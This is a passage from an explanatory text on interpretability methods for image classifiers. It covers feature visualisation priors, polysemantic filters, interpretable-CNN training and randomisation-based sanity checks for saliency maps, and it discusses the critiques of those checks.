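The synthesised images looked almost like photographs, and the method also worked for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet-50. This could be because the designs of these two networks differ more from that of the network the generator had learned to invert. Their greater depth could also explain the decline, since gradients may propagate less well through deeper networks.

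If a picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, the generator may have added it, because it learned from ImageNet photographs, in which lawn mowers presumably often stand on grass. This weakens Nguyen and colleagues' argument that the grass should make us more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. The inverse networks added detail in the same way when they coloured grass green from grey codes. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognisable its picture was.

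Their group's next method, plug-and-play generative networks, added a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input. According to *Feature Visualization*, such a prior supplies a gradient towards more probable images. Combining this gradient with the gradient for a class turns the classifier into an image generator that can produce many different examples. The prior also makes it reasonable to maximise the class probability, because it keeps the search away from images that merely lack the features of other classes.

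### Fixing the strength of each wave

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) returned to a weaker prior because the Fourier recipe failed on newer networks, however many shifts and rotations they added. They generated ten images for each of the 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer and averaged the images' Fourier spectra. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Older networks such as VGG had not shown this problem.

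Their method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude r, which is its strength, from its phase φ, which is its position. It fixes every magnitude at the average for natural images and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[L(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))], with r = E_x|F(x)|.

F is the Fourier transform, L is the response to be maximised, and τ is a random crop with added noise. Optimising only the phase halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need to choose a penalty weight. Fel and colleagues justify this choice with psychological experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

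The magnitudes also determine the image's length as a vector, so MACO applies a stricter form of Erhan and colleagues' constraint that fixes the contrast of every wave. An average spectrum contains no objects, so it cannot add grass to a picture of a lawn mower. But MACO cannot draw an image made entirely of fine stripes, even if a unit responds best to one. The fine patterns in the transformer's earlier pictures did excite its logits, and MACO excludes them without showing that they are unimportant to the network.

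Fel and colleagues report that their method scores better than earlier methods without learned priors. One score, plausibility, measures how closely a picture for a class resembles real images of that class. They excluded generators from the comparison because a learned prior would inevitably do well. This is sensible, but it also shows that plausibility measures realism rather than how faithfully the picture represents the network.

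MACO also produces a transparency map from the pixel gradients already computed during the search. It averages these gradients over all steps, as in SmoothGrad, and fades out areas that they barely changed. Without this map, the image's background would be filled in whether or not it helped activate the unit, a problem Yosinski and colleagues had tackled by clipping.

### One unit, several pictures

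A "bell pepper" unit has to respond to red, green and yellow peppers, whole or sliced. If the search starts from noise, a red pepper may begin to form in one part of the image and a green one in another, leaving fragments of both. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) proposed making a separate picture for each facet, meaning each kind of image the unit responds to.

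For a class unit, "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and records their activations in a late layer. It reduces these activations to two dimensions and groups them into ten clusters. For each cluster, ordinary activation maximisation then starts from the average of the 15 photographs nearest the centre. For the "grocery store" unit, the resulting images showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. The network sometimes classified the pictures of produce more confidently as "fig" or "custard apple" than as "grocery store".

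Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence that the facets reflect what the unit responds to, and are not just left over from the photographs used to make the starting images. The starting image influences which facet appears but does not determine the final picture. When they started from a blend of two photographs, the search usually produced one facet or the other, with different details from the originals. Starting from a stuffed pepper produced a whole pepper. For one hidden unit, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog.

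Random starts can also reveal variety. Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained four versions of a vehicle's wheel from four starts for one unit, unlike the near-identical patterns that Erhan and colleagues had found in their small networks. *Feature Visualization* makes several pictures at once and rewards them for being different. For each picture it computes a matrix G, which records how strongly pairs of feature maps respond in the same places:

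G_ij = Σ A^i · A^j, summed over all positions.

The search then maximises the unit's response together with a diversity term, the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices of different pictures. For one GoogLeNet unit, the ordinary picture resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The diversity term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, merely to make the pictures less alike.

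#### Units with unrelated facets

Some units respond to things with no obvious connection. One GoogLeNet unit responds to cats, foxes and cars. Nguyen and colleagues found a hidden unit whose synthesised image seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it better. They could not tell whether the unit truly responded to a mixture or their clustering had failed to separate its facets.

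When a unit responds to several patterns, a single synthesised image does not show how the unit combines them and can be misleading. Suppose p measures the evidence for a cat's face and q the evidence for a car. If the unit computes ReLU(p) + ReLU(q), the search increases both and produces a mixture, even though either pattern alone would excite the unit. If the unit computes max(p, q), only the larger of the two receives a gradient, so the starting image determines whether the result shows a cat or a car.

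Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argue in *Diverse feature visualizations* that the whole set of images that strongly excite a unit reveals more about it than the single best image. They found that earlier methods had underestimated how varied these images are, even for units in fairly low layers. Nguyen and colleagues had seen no clear facets in the first two layers of their network, but increasing variety from the third layer onward.

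*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) averages real image patches instead of synthesising a picture. It uses up to 100 of the patches that excite a unit most, giving more weight to stronger responses. In VGG-M, a relative of AlexNet, the average showed a clear dog's face or flower for some units, but was a blur for others because their patches had little in common. The blur is useful because it shows that no single picture would describe the unit, whereas a synthesised picture looks sharp even for these units.

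Published galleries can also make units seem simpler than they are. Yosinski and colleagues hand-picked their examples of hidden units to show variety and interpretability. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead showed the first filters of each layer and found most of the patterns complex and hard to name.

### Transformers and learned directions

If a single unit can mix unrelated patterns, a combination of units may be a better thing to visualise. The algorithm barely changes. Write a(x) for the list of a layer's activations and v for a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations. The search maximises

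L(x) = Σ_k v_k · a_k(x).

Maximising a weighted sum of unit activations is the same as the ordinary search for one unit when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Feature Visualization* added the direction for a "black and white" unit to that for a "mosaic" unit and got an image of a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often gave interpretable images, though less often than single units.

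Fel and colleagues apply MACO to what they call concepts, which are directions that a separate algorithm extracts from a network's activations. They published pictures of the most important concepts in a ResNet-50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The algorithm also marks where each concept occurs in a photograph, so a viewer can compare the synthetic picture with real examples. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on large vision models, still presents MACO as the way to extend feature visualisation to modern deep networks without a learned image generator.

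Fel and colleagues also synthesised images for the logits and internal channels of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. A channel in an early CNN layer depends on a small area of the input, so its synthesised image can only cover an area of that size. A transformer divides the input into patches and can combine information across them from the first layer, so even an early channel can depend on the whole input.

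Pictures of learned concept directions require more trust than pictures of CNN channels. A channel is part of the network, so a picture of it at least depicts something the network computes. A concept direction also depends on the algorithm that found it and the images that algorithm used. A clear picture of the direction shows that some image can excite that combination of units, but not that the network uses the combination as a single feature.

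## Why a clear picture leaves the network unchanged

Image priors have turned synthesised noise into recognisable objects, and altered backward rules have replaced grain with outlines. Neither has made the filters themselves any simpler. The argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc method leaves the weights exactly as they were at the end of training.
2. The weights determine how strongly a filter responds to any image.
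3. Image priors and altered backward rules act only on the picture.
4. So a filter that responds to several unrelated patterns still responds to all of them, however clear its picture becomes.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* that the constraints in these methods give the visualisation a clear meaning but do nothing to refine the network.

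This conclusion is safe, but it does not show that a clear picture is no evidence of a clear filter. For that, filters that mix patterns must also give clear pictures about as often as filters that don't, and whether they do depends largely on the prior.

### A filter for heads and legs

Suppose a filter combines three units in the layer below, which respond to whiskers, claws and fur. It computes 2 × whiskers + 2 × claws + 1 × fur:

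```
patch             whiskers   claws   fur   response
cat's head            4        0      2       10
cat's leg             0        3      2        8
jumble of both        4        3      2       16
```

Without a prior, activation maximisation can put whiskers and claws in the same patch and reach an activation of 16. The picture is a jumble, but it gives the reader some hint that the filter responds to more than one thing. A strong prior excludes the jumble because no real cat looks like that. Of the patches that remain, the head gives the highest activation, so the picture shows a clean cat's head and no part of a leg.

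If the claw weight were zero, a leg would produce a response of only 2. With the strong prior, this purer filter gives the same picture of a head, so the picture cannot be used to tell the two filters apart. The prior that made the picture clear also removed the evidence of mixing. A clear picture is some evidence of a pure filter when the prior is weak, but hardly any when the prior is strong.

The difference matters when a cat's head is hidden behind a sofa. The mixed filter still has a response of 8 to the leg, so the later layers receive almost as strong a signal as they would from a head. Anyone who labelled the filter "cat's head" would misunderstand what the network was responding to. Real photographs may not correct the mistake, because the nine strongest responses in a large collection could all come from heads.

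In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that gradient-based visualisation of a filter in a high layer usually shows its strongest activations and leaves the rest unexplained, because a picture of all of them would be chaotic. They criticise a method that labels filters by the top 0.5% of their activations for the same reason. On a 14×14 feature map, that is about one position per image.

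*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives a slightly different account, in which the picture shows one of the patterns the search could have settled on, which may not be the strongest. A search that started from a photograph of a leg, for example, might settle on a leg. Both papers make the point theoretically and don't measure how often a clear picture conceals a mixed filter.

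### Training each filter to find one part

Zhang and colleagues change the filters instead. They train their interpretable CNN with an additional loss that pushes each filter in the top convolutional layers to respond to a single object part. The training images don't need part labels.

The filter loss uses a set of templates, each a grid of the same size as the feature map. One template for each position describes the ideal response when the part is there, with a peak at that position and negative numbers further away. For a 3×3 feature map, leaving out a scaling factor, the template for the top left looks like this:

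```
template                head only      head and leg
 1     -0.33   -1       10  0  0       10  0  0
-0.33  -1      -1        0  0  0        0  0  0
-1     -1      -1        0  0  0        0  0  8
```

The method measures the fit by multiplying each response by the template's number at the same position and adding the products. The head alone scores 10, but when the leg is also in view, the score falls to 10 − 8 = 2. Another template, which is negative everywhere, represents images without the part, and an inactive feature map fits it best.

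The loss is the negative of the mutual information between the feature map x and the part's location μ, where "absent" counts as a location:

Loss = −Σ_μ p(μ) Σ_x p(x|μ) · log( p(x|μ) / p(x) ).

The probability p(x|μ) grows exponentially with the fit between x and the template for μ. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and here it is high when the feature map shows clearly whether the part is present and, if so, where. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising the loss reduces uncertainty about both the part's presence and its location. In practice, the program takes the position of the strongest response as the part's location and assigns each filter to the category that activates it most strongly.

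This formula does not compare the part a filter responds to in one image with the part it responds to in another. When a cat's head and leg are both in view, the cat filter produces two peaks. The loss penalises this, and training can remove one peak by weakening the filter's response to legs. Experiments are needed to test whether the remaining peak falls on the same part in every photograph.

The interpretable CNN also has a mask, which multiplies the feature map by the template centred on its strongest response and sets negative results to zero. In the example, the mask keeps the head's 10 and removes the leg's 8. The trained network still applies the mask when it classifies new images, so the later layers don't receive the leg's response when the head's is stronger. But the mask does not make the filter purer. If the head is hidden, the leg gives the strongest response, so the mask centres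 on the leg and keeps its response.

#### Did the filters change?

Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained to recognise one of six animals. To compute a filter's part score, they took the top 0.5% of its activations and measured how often the corresponding image regions overlapped each labelled part, such as the head or torso. The score is the proportion for the best-matching part. Purity is the share of a filter's total activation that lies close to its strongest peak, measured before the mask is applied.

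| Network | Part score, ordinary CNN | Part score, interpretable CNN | Purity, mask only | Purity, mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.370 | 0.566 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.253 | 0.465 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.217 | 0.406 |

The part scores rose substantially, but they are calculated from masked feature maps and use only the strongest activations, a selection that Zhang and colleagues criticise in other work. Purity is the better test of whether the filter changed. The filter loss raised purity in all three networks, though in VGG-16 about 43% of the activation still lay away from the main peak.

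Another measure is how much the distance between a filter's peak and fixed landmarks, such as the animal's head, varies between photographs. In VGG-16, this variation, as a fraction of the image diagonal, was 0.139 for the original network, 0.125 with an added ordinary layer, 0.094 with the added layer and the mask, and 0.096 with the filter loss as well. The filter loss therefore brought no further improvement here, although it reduced the variation from 0.134 to 0.126 in the lower of the two modified layers.

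The filter loss had a clearer effect on which animals a filter responded to. In one VGG-16 trained on all six animals, a filter's average peak response was about 12 times as strong for its own category as for the others with the loss, and about three times as strong with the mask alone. When people named the parts by hand, they assigned 56% of the cat network's filters to the eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth, and 75% of the horse network's filters to the torso.

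The interpretable networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones at choosing among the six animals. Accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M, though the interpretable networks had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain part of this gain. The ordinary networks did better at deciding whether one particular animal was present. They were also usually more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to an image to mislead the network.

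The method assumes that each image contains a single object, and it suits only high layers, because low layers mostly represent textures. When there are many categories, each gets few filters. Zhang and colleagues also left out residual networks, whose shortcuts mix patterns from different filters in one feature map.

### Penalising the wrong pixels

Training can also act on the saliency map directly. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) ask an annotator to mark pixels that should not matter, and then penalise the network for being sensitive to them. Their loss is

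Σ_n −log p_n(correct class) + λ₁ Σ_nd (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

A_nd is 1 if the annotator marked pixel d of image n and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability the network assigns to class k for image n. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ. The middle term contains the gradient with respect to the pixels, but training lowers this term by changing the weights.

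They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network with no convolutional layers scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares and applied the penalty there, its test accuracy matched the roughly 96% that the same design achieves on ordinary MNIST.

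Another experiment used tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. Penalising the network for using the corners made it use the top row instead, although this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough if every training batch included annotated examples.

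Ross and colleagues also developed a method that needs no annotations. They train one network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train another with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the normal accuracy. The procedure produces several networks that classify well for different reasons, and an expert still has to choose among them.

### Sharper maps from adversarial training

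Adversarial training was designed to protect networks against attacks, but it also gives cleaner saliency maps. For every training image x with label y, it looks for the small disturbance δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the disturbed image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} Loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The limit ε applies to the change in each pixel value.

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) applied SmoothGrad to networks trained with and without adversarial training. (They are not the Zhang and Zhu who wrote the 2018 survey.) The adversarially trained networks gave sparser maps that followed the objects' contours, which suggested that they relied more on shape and less on texture.

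They then tested this without saliency maps, by repainting test photographs in other styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ordinary network correctly classified only 7.25% of the repainted images whose originals it had classified correctly. One adversarially trained network scored 20.51%, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs (61.85% against 72.02%). An ordinary network deliberately undertrained to about 60% accuracy scored 7.16% on the repainted images, so lower accuracy does not explain the difference, and in this case the cleaner maps reflected a real change in what the network used.

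In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) add smoothing to adversarial training. They blur the feature maps after an early layer, mix the blurred channels using learned weights, and add the result to the original maps. This blur is part of the network and affects every classification, whereas the blur Yosinski and colleagues used as an image prior affected only the synthesised picture.

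Their theoretical argument concerns a single-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth function. When the input changes from x to x′, the gradient map changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖,

so training that lowers the curvature H″ or the size of the weights makes the map steadier. The bound does not cover a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the raw gradient maps sparser, raising their Gini index (a measure of how concentrated the values are) from 0.49 to 0.68. Adding smoothing left the index almost unchanged, at 0.67. But adversarial training also made the maps change more relative to changes in the logits. Smoothing reversed much of this increase on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Imagenette, but hardly any of it on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the ordinary network's raw gradient maps changed the least relative to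 changes in the logits.

### A description need not change its object

One reply to the fixed-weights argument is that a description should not change what it describes. If a hospital uses a particular CNN, its doctors need to know about that network, not a retrained one with neater filters. Leaving the weights unchanged is therefore an advantage of post-hoc methods. The reply is correct, but a description that omits the leg is still incomplete.

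*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* offers a fuller description without retraining. It finds peaks in a filter's feature maps across many photographs and keeps those whose positions stay steady relative to patterns in the layer above. Each kept pattern becomes a node in a graph, so the cat filter would get one node for heads and another for legs. Zhang and Zhu report in their survey that, with only three marked examples of a part, the nodes located it in new photographs with about a third less error than the next-best method. However, the graph describes only object parts and treats textures as noise.

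Another approach, described in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), divides the filter without changing what the network computes. It applies to channels that serve two classes and are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The method replaces one such channel with a channel for each of the two concepts and a third that makes up any difference from the original output.

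Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, remove the need for class labels and the extra correcting channel. Their method collects the inputs that excite a unit most and calculates how much each unit below contributed. In the cat example, the contributions of whiskers, claws and fur are (8, 0, 2) for the head and (0, 6, 2) for the leg. A clustering algorithm separates these two patterns, and the method then builds a subunit for each. Weights that clearly belong to one pattern go to its subunit, and shared weights are split equally. The head subunit gets weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the leg subunit gets 0, 2 and 0.5:

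```
patch          head subunit   leg subunit   sum
cat's head          9              1         10
cat's leg           1              7          8
```

The sum always equals the original response, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Sparse autoencoders, a better-known way of separating mixed units, learn a new set of features that reproduce the activations only approximately.

This fits the fixed-weights argument, because the rest of the network still receives the sum, 10 or 8, and the mixing remains in its behaviour. But people can now inspect the head and leg responses separately, or alter one without the other. However, Bağcı and colleagues also start from the strongest activations. If they collected too few, the sample might contain only heads, and the method would miss the leg, as a synthesised picture does.

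### The AlexNet redesign

Pictures can also lead people to build a better network. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised the first two layers of AlexNet, they found that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that arise when a network samples an image too sparsely. They then trained a new network whose first-layer filters measured 7×7 pixels instead of 11×11 and moved two pixels at a time instead of four.

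The share of validation images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, and the error for the top guess fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. Some of the gain may have come from another change, since the new network also had full connections in three later layers where AlexNet had sparse ones. Separately, pictures of the first layer during training showed a few filters dominating the others, so Zeiler and Fergus limited the size of each filter's weights.

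A picture of a filter can suggest a useful experiment even if it describes the filter incompletely, which is a good reason to make one. This is consistent with the fixed-weights argument, because visualising the old AlexNet's filters did not improve the network. The improvement came from a new design and new training. The error rates are the evidence that the redesign worked, not the cleaner pictures of the new filters.

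### Tidier maps without better reasoning

Training a network to give neat explanations can greatly reduce its accuracy. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%, or to 80.8% with smoothing. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, or to 66.6% with smoothing. The networks withstood attacks much better, but anyone who wanted only clearer maps would be giving up a lot of accuracy to get them.

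Using explanations in training doesn't have to lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues give more weight to training images whose explanations are unstable. To test stability, they add adversarial noise outside the region highlighted by a heatmap and check whether the prediction and the heatmap stay the same. For an interpretable CNN trained on photographs of birds, this raised accuracy from 66.2% to 73.4%, but the overlap between its heatmaps and the birds rose only from 21.87% to 22.52%. Giving more weight to difficult images, without using explanations, had already raised accuracy to 71.8%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on explanations.

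A neater map may also hide a dependence that is still there. As in the saturation example, a gradient can be zero even where the output depends entirely on the input. A network could in principle satisfy Ross and colleagues' penalty by relying on the grey square without being sensitive to small changes in it. On Decoy MNIST the network evidently did not do this, because accuracy recovered when the squares became random, but the saliency map alone could not have ruled it out.

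In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between better saliency maps and better generalisation. They used tasks, including medical ones, in which experts had marked the relevant region of some images. Training with these marks improved accuracy on test data that differed from the training data, but how far a method moved the maps towards the marked regions did not correspond strongly to how well the network generalised. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular region of the image. For example, if one hospital's scans are brighter than another's, the difference affects the whole image.

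People may still trust a network more when its maps are neater. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without revealing which network had produced them. The students rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" on a five-point scale. Agreement averaged 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for the smoothed, adversarially trained ones, which were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

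## Dependence on the trained network: randomisation tests and their critics

A viewer cannot tell from a neat saliency map whether it depends on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for a trained Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

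"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and then recomputing the saliency map. If the map stays the same, it was not explaining anything the network had learned. For example, the gradient of the linear function 3x₁ + x₂ is (3, 1), and it becomes (−0.2, 0.5) if random weights of −0.2 and 0.5 replace the learned ones. An edge detector uses only the image, so its output would not change, and it would be useless for finding a fault in the network.

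### Two ways to destroy the learning

One test replaces the learned weights with small random numbers. The cascading form starts with the layer that produces the class scores and randomises one layer after another towards the pixels, until no learned weights remain. The independent form randomises a single layer and keeps the learned weights everywhere else. After each change, Adebayo and colleagues made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map.

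The other test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled "7". Adebayo and colleagues trained this network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do so only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

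They ran the weight test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, scrambling it in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a small CNN and on a network without convolutional layers, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
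- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows
- the correlation between the maps' HOG (edge-direction) features.

As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures were close to zero.

### Which methods passed

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both as passing. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel. Their maps showed almost no change, whichever layers were randomised. For an Inception v4 trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

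However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. On SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird remained visible in their maps after many layers had lost their weights, and the rank correlation stayed high with absolute values. Without absolute values, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Three pixels are enough to show how this can happen:

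```
brightness             0     1     4
trained gradient       0.5   0.5   0.5     product   0   0.5    2.0
random gradient       -0.7   0.6  -0.4     product   0   0.6   -1.6
```

If the signs are ignored, the pixels have the same order in both products, because the brightest pixel dominates whatever the gradient is. The rank correlation is therefore 1, compared with −0.5 when the signs are included.

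Shuffling the labels led to similar results. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit stayed easy to see. Guided backpropagation did change visibly in this test, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted the map as an explanation.

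### How an untrained network draws outlines

Nie and colleagues' theory explains why guided backpropagation returns the image when the filters are random. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even the true gradient can pick out edges in an untrained network. Their example has one filter, a ReLU and an output that adds up all the responses. Here is a one-dimensional version, with a row of eight pixels and an arbitrary filter with weights of 2 and −1:

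```
pixels       1   1   1   1   5   5   5   5
responses      1   1   1  -3   5   5   5
gradient         1   1  -1   2   1   1
```

The gradient row leaves out the two end pixels. The ReLU blocks only the response of −3 at the edge. Each pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights connecting it to unblocked responses. Where the row is uniform, this sum is 2 − 1 = 1. Each pixel beside the edge is missing one of the two weights, so its gradient differs. The edge therefore stands out even though the filter has learned nothing.

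Some of what appears in a saliency map may come from the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained CNNs can perform useful tasks, such as removing noise from a photograph. A map that does not depend on the weights might still reveal something about the architecture, but it would suit only questions whose answers depend only on the architecture.

They also set every part of a photograph except its edges to zero, and the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same. A faithful map of a network that recognised objects by their outlines would also look like an edge detector's output, so the resemblance alone does not show that a method is unreliable. Stronger evidence against these methods is that the outlines remain when the network's weights are random.

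### Signs and black pixels

Adebayo and some of the same colleagues had already published the weight test in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a note that their method did poorly because of how the test compared maps.

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they get no attribution. They therefore tie at zero in both maps, whatever the weights, which raises the rank correlation of the absolute values. Two lists that are both zero in the same half of their positions and hold random positive numbers elsewhere have a rank correlation above 0.8.

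Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When they used absolute values and excluded black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. It stayed above zero because both maps were still multiplied by the digit's brightness. Maps made by multiplying the same digits by unrelated random numbers had a correlation of 0.42. With the signs kept, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

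They therefore recommend showing positive and negative scores in different colours. The scores for parts of the digit 8 then visibly changed sign as the weights became random. They also point out that the total of the scores shrank towards zero, a change hidden by rescaling each map to full brightness.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues reported the correlations both with and without absolute values, and agreed that randomisation scrambles the signs. The remaining dispute was mostly about how people read the maps. Integrated gradients pass the test when the signed values are compared but fail when the maps are viewed as pictures of absolute values, and Sundararajan and Taly accept that people usually look at the pictures. They also make clear that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that the test did not show it to be untrustworthy.

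Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They add that conclusions drawn from images do not transfer directly to text.

### The task as a confounder

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A map for an untrained network might highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, while a map for a trained network should highlight it because it matters. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were sound. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the middle.

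The task is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both sides of a comparison. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld propose to compare maps across several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x).

S is the saliency map, M_t the network trained on task t, M′ an untrained network, and Pr(t | x) the probability that image x belongs to task t. The tasks can include artificial ones in which a trained network has to use image features that an untrained network would not single out.

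In one such task, they deleted the lower half of some MNIST digits and trained a CNN to recognise which digits were incomplete. For intact digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In a second task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image, and trained one CNN to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first CNN and the shape for the second.

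They also put pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, with only one in each pair determining the label, and trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. For an espresso next to a baboon, this network's guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps for an untrained network and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet highlighted both.

These results come from example pictures, without a measured similarity, but they refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They are compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that the map hardly depends on the chosen class within one network. Yona and Greenfeld compared differently trained networks, and training affects which parts of the image reach the map. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation could still mislead someone using it to check whether a network had learned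 anything.

Guided backpropagation and the raw gradient both pass the test when the tasks are suitable. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, and they don't recommend guided backpropagation for passing it.

### What survives scrambling from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined a contradiction between tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do poorly in tests that randomise the weights, but they beat the raw gradient and integrated gradients in tests that blur the highest-scoring parts of a photograph and measure the fall in the class score. Binder and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the similarity measure and the order in which the weights are scrambled.

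The part of SSIM that compares patterns is, apart from small constants,

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window. Their covariance, σ_AB, is large when both maps are bright and dark in the same places. For two unrelated patterns of noise it is close to zero, so SSIM is close to zero as well, and the test treats low similarity as a success. A method that returned nothing but fresh noise would get an almost perfect score. Raw gradients resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, so some of their success in the test could come from their graininess.

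Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers do not respond to part of an image, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. Binder and colleagues made LRP maps for VGG-16 before and after scrambling all but its first 12 layers. In both cases, the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course got low scores, while the outline of a fish and the golf ball were visible.

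Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the weights are randomised. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, with the weak ones a tenth as large. When the weighted sum of the strong activations is positive, that of the weak ones exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore still highlight regions with strong activations.

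Shortcut connections preserve even more of the original signal. In a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values after a layer near the output was randomised, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map hardly changed, which was appropriate given how similar the logits remained.

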